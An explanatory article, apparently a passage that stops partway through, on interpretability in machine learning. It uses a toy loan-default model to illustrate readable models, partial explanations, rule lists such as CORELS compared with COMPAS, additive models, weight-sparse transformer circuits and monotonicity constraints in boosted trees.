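# Full and partial interpretability: readable models, monotonicity constraints, variable importance, local surrogates and saliency maps

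## What it means to understand a model fully or partly

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. For example, a bank's model takes facts about an applicant and returns the chance of default, and a hospital's takes a scan and returns the chance of a tumour. In the kind of machine learning called supervised learning, an algorithm rather than a person produces this function, using a large collection of past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. To automate a decision, an organisation then feeds the prediction into a decision rule, as Lipton explains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). A spam filter, for instance, discards every message whose score passes some threshold.

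Once training ends, the model's function is fixed, and in principle someone could write it down. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat machine-learned models and Newton's laws as the same kind of object, different only in size. But size affects whether a person can follow the calculation. A person can work through Newton's formula for gravity with a pencil, whereas one prediction of a neural network can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar, in the book chapter *Methods Overview*, sees no chance that a person could follow them.

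"Interpretability" loosely means how well people can understand a model. A model is fully interpretable when a person can follow how all its inputs jointly determine the output, whatever the input. It is partially interpretable when people know some true or approximate facts about it but don't understand the whole computation. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or whose owner keeps its workings secret.

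### Reasons to look inside

A model can pass the usual accuracy tests and still make important mistakes. Lipton imagines an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. It could label everything orange a basketball and still score well on new pictures from the same source. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar retells a real case in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because doctors had treated those patients earlier and more aggressively. The researchers caught the problem only because they could read the model. If a hospital had used it to decide who could wait, patients with asthma might have lost the treatment that had kept them alive.

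The person affected by a decision has a different need. An applicant who wants to contest a refused loan has to know what the refusal was based on, if only to check that the lender had the facts right. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A defendant has to see how the entries combine to tell whether an error changed the score.

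Scientists want to know how a model's inputs relate to the outcome it predicts. One group that Molnar describes used a model to predict almond yields from fertiliser use, and then had to work out how fertiliser affected the predictions, because they would have learned little about almonds from a yield forecast alone. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model nobody can understand even in part has little or no scientific value.

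*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces all of these needs to incomplete statements of the problem. A lender can't write down everything it means by a fair and safe decision, so it can't rely on testing the model against a list, and someone has to examine how the model reaches its decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where mistakes have minor consequences or where long use has already validated the system, and they mention ad servers and sorting mail by postal code as examples.

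### A loan model small enough to read

Suppose a lender predicts the chance of default from two facts. The first, u, is credit utilisation: the share of available credit that the applicant is using, from 0 to 1. The second, m, is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The model is

f(u, m) = 0.1 + 0.2u + 0.6um

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Among the applicants u is uniform between 0 and 1, half of them have missed a payment, and the two facts are independent.

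Applicant A uses all available credit and has missed a payment, so u = 1, m = 1 and the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9. Applicant B has u = 0.6 and m = 1, which gives 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.58. The lender refuses both.

| Utilisation u | Score, no missed payment | Score, missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The last term of the formula makes the effect of each input depend on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction. When m = 0, that term is zero and the score is 0.1 + 0.2u. When m = 1, the two utilisation terms combine and the score is 0.1 + 0.8u, so utilisation counts four times as much after a missed payment. No single number describes how much a missed payment matters in this model, because it adds 0.6u to the score, which is 0.6 for A, 0.36 for B and zero for someone with no card debt.

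Anyone with the formula can also work out exactly whom the lender refuses. The score never exceeds 0.3 without a missed payment, but with one it reaches 0.5 when u = 0.5. The lender therefore refuses applicants who have missed a payment and use at least half of their credit, and these make up a quarter of all applicants. B could get the loan by cutting utilisation from 0.6 to just under 0.5. A critic might object that the model ignores missed payments by people who carry no balance, and the lender would have to defend that choice or retrain the model.

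All this is knowledge about the loan formula, and it doesn't show whether real borrowers' defaults follow that formula. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) illustrates the point with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but yield almost the same regression line. Someone who has only the line, however well they understand it, can't tell which dataset it came from.

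### From full transparency to light constraints

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions, places models on a spectrum. It runs from fully transparent models, in which a person can see how all the variables are "jointly related", to models that are "lightly constrained in model form". Her examples of lightly constrained models are one whose designers force the output to increase as one variable increases, and one designed to use, other things being equal, the variables that experts consider important.

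Suppose the lender published only that the score never falls when utilisation rises and the payment record stays the same. The loan model satisfies this monotonicity constraint, but so would a model that gave utilisation the same slope for everybody, or one that ignored missed payments altogether. The constraint concerns one variable at a time, so it doesn't show how utilisation and missed payments jointly affect the score.

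In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) build the spectrum of interpretability into model training. The algorithm minimises the average prediction error plus a penalty for being difficult to understand, subject to any hard constraints, and both the penalty and the constraints depend on the field. For tables of meaningful variables, such as loan data, Rudin and colleagues generally prefer a fully interpretable model. They contrast it with models whose calculations people can follow only in part, and with models whose individual predictions people can understand without understanding the whole model.

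Lipton instead divides the subject by what the person is supposed to understand. In the strictest sense, which he calls simulatability, a model is transparent if someone can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The loan model passes easily, but a linear model with thousands of terms does not. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees (which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions) are inherently readable. A deep enough tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network.

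A weaker standard, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. In the loan model, 0.1 is the score of someone with no utilisation, 0.2 is the weight of utilisation with a clean record, and 0.6 is the extra weight after a missed payment. Lipton warns against accepting such meanings without checking them. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. His third kind of transparency concerns the training algorithm. A proof that the algorithm always reaches a unique solution, for instance, can be reassuring, but it does not help B.

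Lipton treats explanation after the fact as a separate matter. A procedure can extract useful information from a trained model without showing how the model works, just as people can give reasons for their choices even though nobody can inspect their brains.

A person can also simulate a model without understanding it. A clerk could compute a forty-term formula correctly for every applicant and still not know which kinds of applicants it rejects. Full interpretability in Rudin's sense requires that understanding, and there is no agreed test for it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes one. It treats the model as a network of calculations, splits it into pieces, and counts the model as inherently explainable if every piece and every required combination of pieces has a valid description. This is only a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in another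 way.

### Three meanings of "partial"

People who call a model partially interpretable may be claiming quite different things, and the loan model can illustrate each of them.

Someone who partly understands a model may know a property that is guaranteed to hold for the whole model. For example, "the score never falls as utilisation rises" is true of every possible applicant. But this statement contains no numbers, so nobody can use it to compute a score or find out why applicant B got 0.58.

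Or they may have a description of part of the model's behaviour, such as a ranking of the variables or an approximation near one case. An example is "Around applicant B, each extra 0.01 of utilisation adds 0.008 to the score". This is exactly right for B but wrong by a factor of four for somebody with a clean record. Anyone who has the formula can easily spot that error, but the people who use such descriptions usually don't have it. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) consider the main weakness of local approximations to be that users typically don't know how accurate the approximation is or over which region it holds.

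Finally, they may have a full explanation for some inputs and none for the rest. For example, the lender might publish one rule, "approve anyone who has not missed a payment", and send everybody else to the secret formula. Suppose this rule fully explains the decision for half of the applicants. Schwartz and colleagues call such an explanation sufficient, meaning that all inputs that share it receive the same prediction. The readable part's coverage is the share of inputs it handles by itself, here 50 per cent. A and B are in the other half, so they get no explanation.

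The term "partially interpretable" has more than one meaning in the literature. Schwartz and colleagues use it only for hybrids that pass hard cases to a black box. Molnar uses it for a model with readable parts, such as a regression with hundreds of variables where one can still look up a single coefficient. A claim of partial interpretability is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether it covers every input and whether it is exact where it applies.

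### Reach, origin and faithfulness

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, and a local one gives the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejected loan application in Doshi-Velez and Kim's example. This distinction is separate from the one between full and partial explanations. The monotonicity guarantee is global but very incomplete, while the sum 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.36 is local and accounts for all of B's score. Molnar notes that many global methods report averages. Moving utilisation from 0 to 1 adds an average of 0.5 to the loan score across all applicants, but it adds 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half.

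Explanations also differ in origin. Interpretability is built in (or intrinsic) when designers restrict the model in advance so that people can read it. An explanation is post-hoc when a separate procedure produces it from a finished model. The two categories can overlap. Molnar observes that in a linear regression, multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value for that variable and subtracting the variable's average effect gives Shapley values, which are usually classed as post-hoc. Simplified explanations can also be useful for readable models. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a readable lending model and then added shorter explanations of single decisions, each consistent with the full model.

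An explanation of any scope or origin is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this highlighting because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

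Matching the model's outputs isn't enough either. If the lender posts a warning letter after every missed payment, an imitation of the loan model that used "received a letter" in place of m would reproduce every score, although the lender's function doesn't use letters. The imitation would have perfect fidelity, which is the term researchers use for agreement in outputs, but it would give a false reason for the scores. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear approximation that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too, but COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders can't read COMPAS to check, because it is secret.

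Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable, and they prefer to measure how faithful a method is for different models and inputs. They say that a claim of built-in interpretability needs checking like any other. That seems right for neural networks with a supposedly readable component, though checking a formula with three numbers takes only a minute.

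### When the lender hides the formula

If the lender keeps the formula secret, the loan model becomes a black box to outsiders, even though it is simple enough for a schoolchild to follow. What they can still learn about the model depends on what they are allowed to see.

If A and B see only their own results, each knows only that the lender said no. If they also see their scores and compare them, they can learn slightly more. Their scores differ by 0.32 and their utilisation by 0.4, which suggests a slope of 0.8. That is correct for both of them, but they can't tell from it that the slope drops to 0.2 for people with clean records.

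An outsider who can submit invented applicants does much better. Four queries, at the corners where u and m are each 0 or 1, return 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. Utilisation adds 0.2 at one value of m and 0.8 at the other, which reveals the interaction. If the outsider also knows that the score follows a straight line in u for each value of m, those four numbers determine the whole formula. Without that knowledge, the outsider can't be certain of the score for any applicant between the corners. Querying every corner also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations.

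Because outsiders can rebuild a model from queries, lenders have a reason to reveal little, even where the law requires them to explain a refusal. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, look for explanations that are true to the model and still protect it. Their method takes the rule that the applicant met and adds conditions that the applicant also meets. For B, the rule is "missed payment and utilisation of at least 0.5", and the lender could reply "missed payment and utilisation between 0.5 and 0.7". The lender refuses everyone who fits that description, so the explanation is faithful by their definition, although it doesn't cover all refusals. B now knows a true and sufficient reason for the decision but can't tell from it whether to raise or lower utilisation. The lender would refuse B again at 0.8 and approve B at 0.49.

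## Models that can be read in full

The loan formula has two inputs and one interaction, so anyone with access to it can read it. Training algorithms don't normally produce formulas this simple. An algorithm given fifty columns of data will usually use all fifty and let them interact wherever this slightly reduces the error. People who want a readable model therefore restrict the algorithm before training, mostly by requiring sparsity, additivity or both.

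A sparse model uses few inputs or few conditions. Rudin justifies sparsity on the grounds that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up to get the score, so a reader can study one input without thinking about the others. An additive model with ten yes-or-no inputs needs only ten numbers and a starting value, whereas a model whose inputs interact freely can need 1,024 separate predictions, one for each combination.

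Point scores are both sparse and additive. Trees and rule lists allow any interaction between inputs, so only sparsity keeps them readable. Generalized additive models can have dozens of inputs but keep most of their effects separate.

### Point-scoring systems

A point-scoring system gives each fact about a case a small whole number of points and adds them up. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built one by hand in 1928 to predict parole violations, and doctors have developed hundreds. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a more recent one for New York police officers deciding whether to search someone they have stopped. Its designers began with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut these to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded the weights. A suspicious object counts 3 points, a suspicious bulge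 1, and sights or sounds of criminal activity 1. An officer who notices a bulge and hears criminal activity adds the points to get 2 and compares the total with a fixed threshold.

To learn the points from data, Rudin looks for whole numbers b₁ to bₚ between −10 and 10 that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

Here sᵢ = b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₚxᵢₚ is the total for training case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the logistic loss, which is larger when sᵢ and yᵢ have opposite signs. The second part adds λ for every input the model uses, which makes the model sparse. A total of s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so 0 points means 50 per cent, 1 point 73 per cent and 2 points 88 per cent.

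The RiskSLIM algorithm replaces the loss with straight-line approximations, solves the easier problem, and adds more lines until it reaches an optimal or nearly optimal set of points. With a moderate number of inputs this takes a few minutes. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months on such a score by hand, adding and dropping variables and rounding. Another method is to fit an ordinary logistic regression, which has the same loss but allows fractional weights, and round the weights, but according to Rudin this tends to give inaccurate models. Trying every combination of points is impractical, since ten inputs already allow about 17 trillion.

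A point score can reproduce all of the lender's decisions. It gives one point for a missed payment and one for utilisation of at least 0.5, and the lender refuses anyone with two points. But the points lose information about risk. Applicants A and B both get two points, although the loan formula gives them 0.9 and 0.58.

### Decision trees and rule lists

A rule list is a simpler relative of the decision tree. The reader goes down a series of if-then rules and stops at the first one that fits the case. The loan decisions need only one rule: "if there is a missed payment and utilisation is at least 0.5, refuse; otherwise approve". The loan scores are much harder to reproduce. Each endpoint (or leaf) of an ordinary tree returns a single number, so a tree that stays within 0.05 of the one-line formula needs ten leaves, eight for applicants who have missed a payment and two for everybody else.

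Most tree software, including the widely used CART and C4.5, is greedy. At each step it picks the question that best separates the outcomes in the current branch, and it never revises an earlier choice. In the loan example, approving everybody gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, and so does a tree that uses only missed payments or only whether utilisation is at least 0.5. An algorithm that chose questions by how many errors each one removed would therefore use neither, although the two together remove every error. CART avoids this failure by measuring how mixed the groups are instead of counting errors, but it can still start with a bad question and need many more to make up for it. Rudin says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

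The alternative is to define the best model and search for it. Rudin minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where size can mean the number of leaves or rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Angelino and colleagues' CORELS algorithm solves this problem for rule lists. It takes a fixed set of conditions, finds the list with the lowest objective value, and proves that no other list built from the set does better. The 122 conditions in their main experiment allow about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion of five, so CORELS has to eliminate most of them without examining them.

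Suppose that λ is 0.01 and CORELS has already found the one-rule loan list. This list makes no mistakes, so its objective is 0.01. CORELS next checks lists that begin with "if there is a missed payment, refuse". This rule decides half of all cases and gets half of those wrong, which is a quarter of the total. Later rules can't correct these errors, because the first rule that fits a case is final. Every list that begins this way therefore has an objective of at least 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, and CORELS can discard them all. To reduce the search further, it keeps only the best order for any given set of conditions. When no candidates are left, the best list found is optimal.

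### CORELS against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. They used it to predict which of these people would face a new criminal charge within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and predicted each part with a list trained on the other nine. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge.

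In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS produced this list or an equivalent one:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A 30-year-old with five prior offences doesn't fit the first two rules but fits the third, and this is the complete reason for the prediction. On average, the lists were right in 66.5 per cent of the test cases and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent, with standard deviations between rounds of 1.8 and 1.9 points. Random forests, boosted trees and several other methods did about as well, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

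Neither result is impressive, because always predicting "no new charge" would have been right for about 54 per cent of these people. CORELS also had the advantage of learning from Broward County records, while COMPAS is a general tool that experts designed around surveys. And if the available data contain little information about who will reoffend, all methods will be limited to the same accuracy, so the similar results are weak evidence about problems where there is more to learn. They are good evidence, though, that on these records the 130-odd factors in COMPAS gave it no advantage over age, sex and the number of prior offences.

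The list also makes it easier to argue about fairness. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of the optimal lists included it. The inputs the lists did use may explain the difference in errors, because black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues don't claim that their list is fair, but a critic can see exactly which rules to object to.

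### Generalized additive models

A point score gives an input a fixed number of points, but many real effects bend. The risk of dying from pneumonia, for instance, may hardly change between 20 and 40 and then rise steeply after 65. A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives every input its own curve:

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

β₀ is a starting value, and g converts the prediction to a scale on which adding makes sense. For probabilities this is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). To trace a prediction, the reader finds the patient's value on each graph, reads off the height of the curve and adds up the heights. With made-up numbers, suppose the starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent, an age of 80 adds 0.9, and another condition subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.7, or a risk of about 15 per cent.

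A GAM has no interactions. The closest additive model to the loan formula, measured by average squared error over the lender's applicants, is −0.05 + 0.5u + 0.3m. It gives A a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9, and it gives someone with a clean record and no card debt −0.05, which can't be a probability. GA²M extends the GAM with terms for selected pairs of inputs, each of which a reader can view as a heat map. In the loan example, adding the pair term 0.6(u − 0.5)(m − 0.5) to the additive model reproduces the loan formula exactly. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) points out that interactions among three or more inputs are much harder to draw.

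The explainable boosting machine is a popular GA²M that borrows its training method from boosting. Ordinary boosting builds hundreds or thousands of small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Nobody can read the result, because every tree may mix several inputs. An explainable boosting machine allows each tree only one input and cycles through the inputs repeatedly, making small corrections. It then adds together all the trees for each input, such as age, to form a single curve. It handles pairs of inputs the same way, so the reader sees one graph for each term even if the model contains thousands of trees.

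The best-known use of such a model is predicting pneumonia risk. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared learning methods for deciding which pneumonia patients could go home with antibiotics and which needed to be hospitalized. About one pneumonia patient in ten dies, according to Caruana's lecture slides (2017). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) applied a GA²M with 56 terms to this problem. Its graphs showed that predicted risk was low and flat for young adults and rose quickly after 67. Risk jumped at 86 and dropped again after 100, possibly because doctors change how aggressively they treat patients at these ages. The graph for asthma showed the deceptively low risk.

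Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the doctors there had given those patients the same extra care. Deleting the asthma term would probably have made the model look slightly worse on such a test, even though it would have made the model safer to use. This repair is easy in an additive model, because a doctor can set the term to zero or redraw the curve without changing any other term. The developers could also add an input that records whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist and train the model again. But somebody has to know enough medicine to find the asthma graph suspicious. The graph accurately shows how the model behaves, and a reader without that knowledge might believe it.

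### What readability costs in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues write that developers often have to choose between accuracy and intelligibility. They say logistic regression, single trees and similar models are often significantly less accurate than boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Rudin refers mainly to tables with meaningful columns, prepared by a competent analyst, and accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for raw pixels and sound. Caruana and colleagues criticize the older readable models, but found that GA²Ms could compete with random forests and neural networks when the inputs were meaningful and not too numerous.

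Rudin expects readable models to lose little or no accuracy on such tables, for several reasons. Tuning the settings of one algorithm often changes its accuracy more than switching to another. Journals tend to reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have an incentive to pick favourable datasets and tune their own method harder than its rivals, which exaggerates the differences. Being able to read a model also helps people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, which a benchmark with a fixed dataset can't measure.

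Rudin also cites a 2018 competition on credit default run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She reports that readable models did just as well on the data as black boxes, and that an additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize.

Her theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given class that predict almost equally well on the same data. If L(f) is a model's error and f* is the best model in the class, the set consists of every f with

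L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

for some small tolerance ε. Data are finite and noisy, so many different models may pass. Rudin reasons that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same table.

Rudin presents this as a conjecture. A large set of near-best models is more likely to include a simple one but doesn't guarantee it, and finding that model can be a very hard search problem. The argument is also weaker where data are plentiful and the signal is strong, since fewer models will then come close to the best one. In recidivism and credit default, by contrast, people's future behaviour is hard to predict from a few facts, so it isn't surprising that simple models predict about as well as complex ones.

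Results were less clear-cut on another New York police dataset, where Angelino and colleagues predicted who among the people searched was carrying a weapon. Logistic regression, boosting and support vector machines found the most weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS found fewer weapons but raised relatively few false alarms, so which model is better depends on how a city weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

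A loss of accuracy is most predictable when the readable form can't express the pattern. An additive model of the loan data is off by up to 0.15 however much data it has, and a small tree can only approximate a slope with steps. The largest losses occur with images, sound and free text, which can have millions of inputs, none of which means much on its own. For tables, the comparisons described here date from 2018 or earlier. They show that a readable model can match the black boxes of that time on noisy problems with meaningful columns. They don't show whether one would match today's boosting software or newer neural networks for tables, so anyone choosing a model now would need to run that comparison on their own data.

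### How a readable model can mislead

A tree that asks ten questions about each case can have 1,024 leaves, far too many to keep in mind, though any single case takes only ten steps. Sudjianto and Zhang rate decision trees four stars out of four for explaining single cases and two and a half for the model as a whole, while GAMs get three and a half for both. The ratings are the judgements of two specialists at a bank, who didn't test readers. Rudin accepts large models for some purposes. If a lender refused loans under any of several hundred combinations of conditions, for example, each refused applicant would need to see only the combination they met. That wouldn't be enough for a regulator who wanted to know the lender's policy.

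Correlated inputs can make the individual weights meaningless. Suppose two credit bureaus report utilisation to the lender, as u₁ and u₂, and always agree. The term 0.2u could then become 0.1u₁ + 0.1u₂, or 0.5u₁ − 0.3u₂, without changing anyone's score. In the second version, high utilisation reported by one bureau seems to reduce risk. Real inputs seldom agree perfectly, but when they are close, slightly different training data can move the weights from one version towards the other.

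Interactions cause a similar problem even when the inputs are independent. The additive model plus its pair term is algebraically the same function as the original loan formula, but it gives a missed payment a separate effect of 0.3 that the formula lacks. A reader has to know which convention the author used to divide the effects. GAMI-Net, a readable neural network that Sudjianto and Zhang describe, has a constraint that keeps separate effects from mixing with pair effects.

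The inputs to a readable model also have to make sense. A model that used only five pixels of an X-ray would be sparse, but a radiologist could not interpret it. An input calculated from twenty others is also uninterpretable, unless the combination has a name and a meaning.

Rashomon sets create a deeper difficulty because their models can make the same decisions while scoring applicants differently. The loan formula, its additive approximation, the two-point score and the one-rule list all make the same decision for every possible applicant, so a lender comparing only decisions would have no reason to prefer one of them. But for someone with no card debt, a missed payment adds 0.3 to the score in the additive model and nothing in the original formula.

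The same thing happened with CORELS. In three of the ten rounds, the optimal list had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Those three lists would predict a new charge for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, and the other seven would not. When Angelino and colleagues limited the inputs to age and prior offences, CORELS found an even shorter list that was about as accurate. It predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the list that uses sex predicts a new charge and the shorter list does not.

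Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them without losing accuracy, though she notes that other researchers disagree. The choice gives power to whoever makes it, and someone who reads only the published model can't tell what the alternatives were. The variety also limits what scientists can learn from one readable model, so some measure a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set instead.

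### How far reading reaches into neural networks

A very small neural network can be turned into formulas. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If we fix which neurons are on (passing on their input) and which are off, the network is linear. Sudjianto and Zhang use this to rewrite a network as a set of linear models, each valid in its own region of the data. On a toy problem with two inputs, separating points inside a circle from points outside it, a sparsity penalty left them with a little over ten such models. Their network for mortgage defaults had two layers of five neurons, which allow at most 1,024 on-off patterns. Each further neuron can double that number, so the method soon produces far more formulas than anybody could read.

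For image recognition, Rudin describes a network in which only the final step is readable. It compares parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and chooses the species by a weighted sum of the similarities. This sum is how the network actually decides, but the layers that calculate the similarities are as obscure as in any other network, so by the definition used here the model is partially interpretable.

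Researchers at OpenAI have come closest to making language models that can be read in full. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, to predict the next token (a word or fragment) of Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Most of the models had eight layers and could process 256 tokens at a time.

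They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it. An early layer computes one signal that is positive for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to end, an attention head (a component that fetches information from earlier in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second signal to the current position, which determines whether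 the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit determines whether to close one or two levels of brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The mistake occurred in the circuit, in the complete model, and in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting failures that nobody had looked for before is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the circuit.

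But Gao and colleagues read only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that seemed simple, and they describe the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, as only partially interpretable. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. So far, the researchers have found it difficult to build models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

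A readable circuit for one task leaves most of the network unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined single weights across all kinds of text. They sampled non-zero weights, deleted each in turn, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short descriptions of those places, for example "after verbs of speech". On new text, restoring the weight only where its description applied had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25 per cent. To rule out vague descriptions, each could apply to at most half of the text.

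| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, but the figures in the table come from the strictest test, which used ten separate samples of new text. Sparse training helps, since the sparse story model did about six times as well as its ordinary counterpart. But at least 85 per cent of the surviving weights in both sparse models had no short description that passed this test. The descriptions that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did find cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the calculation.

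## Monotonicity constraints: how they are built in, what they guarantee and what they cost

Few people will ever read a boosted ensemble of a thousand trees, or more than a handful of circuits in a neural network. But before training such a model, a lender can require it to have a certain property, for example that the predicted risk never falls when the number of missed payments rises. This provides much less than a readable formula, but the training software can enforce the property exactly, and it holds for every possible applicant.

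### One input, several inputs and pairs of inputs

A model f is increasing in an input if raising that input never lowers the output while the other inputs stay fixed. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the definition as

f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, x₋ᵢ) for every c > 0

where xᵢ is the input in question and x₋ᵢ stands for all the others. The output may stay the same, so "increasing" here only means "never decreasing". The inequality has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no real applicant has. For an input such as income, which should lower the risk, the inequality points the other way.

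If a model is increasing in each of several inputs, its output can't fall when they all rise together, because the joint change is equivalent to raising them one at a time, and no step lowers the output. The loan formula is increasing in both inputs because its slope in u is 0.2 + 0.6m and a missed payment adds 0.6u, neither of which is ever negative.

Pairwise monotonicity compares two inputs. Suppose a lender counts payments that are up to three months late and, separately, payments that are later than that. A model could be increasing in both counts and still add 0.10 to the score for a short delay and 0.05 for a long one. A customer whose payment is almost three months late could then improve their score by waiting a little longer. Strong pairwise monotonicity rules this out by requiring

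f(a + c, b) ≥ f(a, b + c) for every c > 0

where a is the number of long delays, b is the number of short ones, and everything else stays fixed. Constraining each count separately isn't enough. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a credit model that met the separate constraints but violated the pairwise one for applicants with many late payments.

Similar pairs are common. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) lists recent missed payments against older ones, and felonies against misdemeanours.

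### How boosted trees enforce a direction

Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees. A sum of increasing functions is increasing, so the whole model is increasing if every tree is. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used boosting libraries, make each tree increasing by restricting its splits and bounding its leaf values (Koklev, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, 2025).

Suppose the algorithm evaluates a split of applicants at a utilisation of 0.5. The low-utilisation group on the left would get 0.2 and the high-utilisation group on the right would get 0.6. These values are in the required order, so the algorithm may make the split. If they were the other way round, the algorithm would reject the split, however much that split reduced the error.

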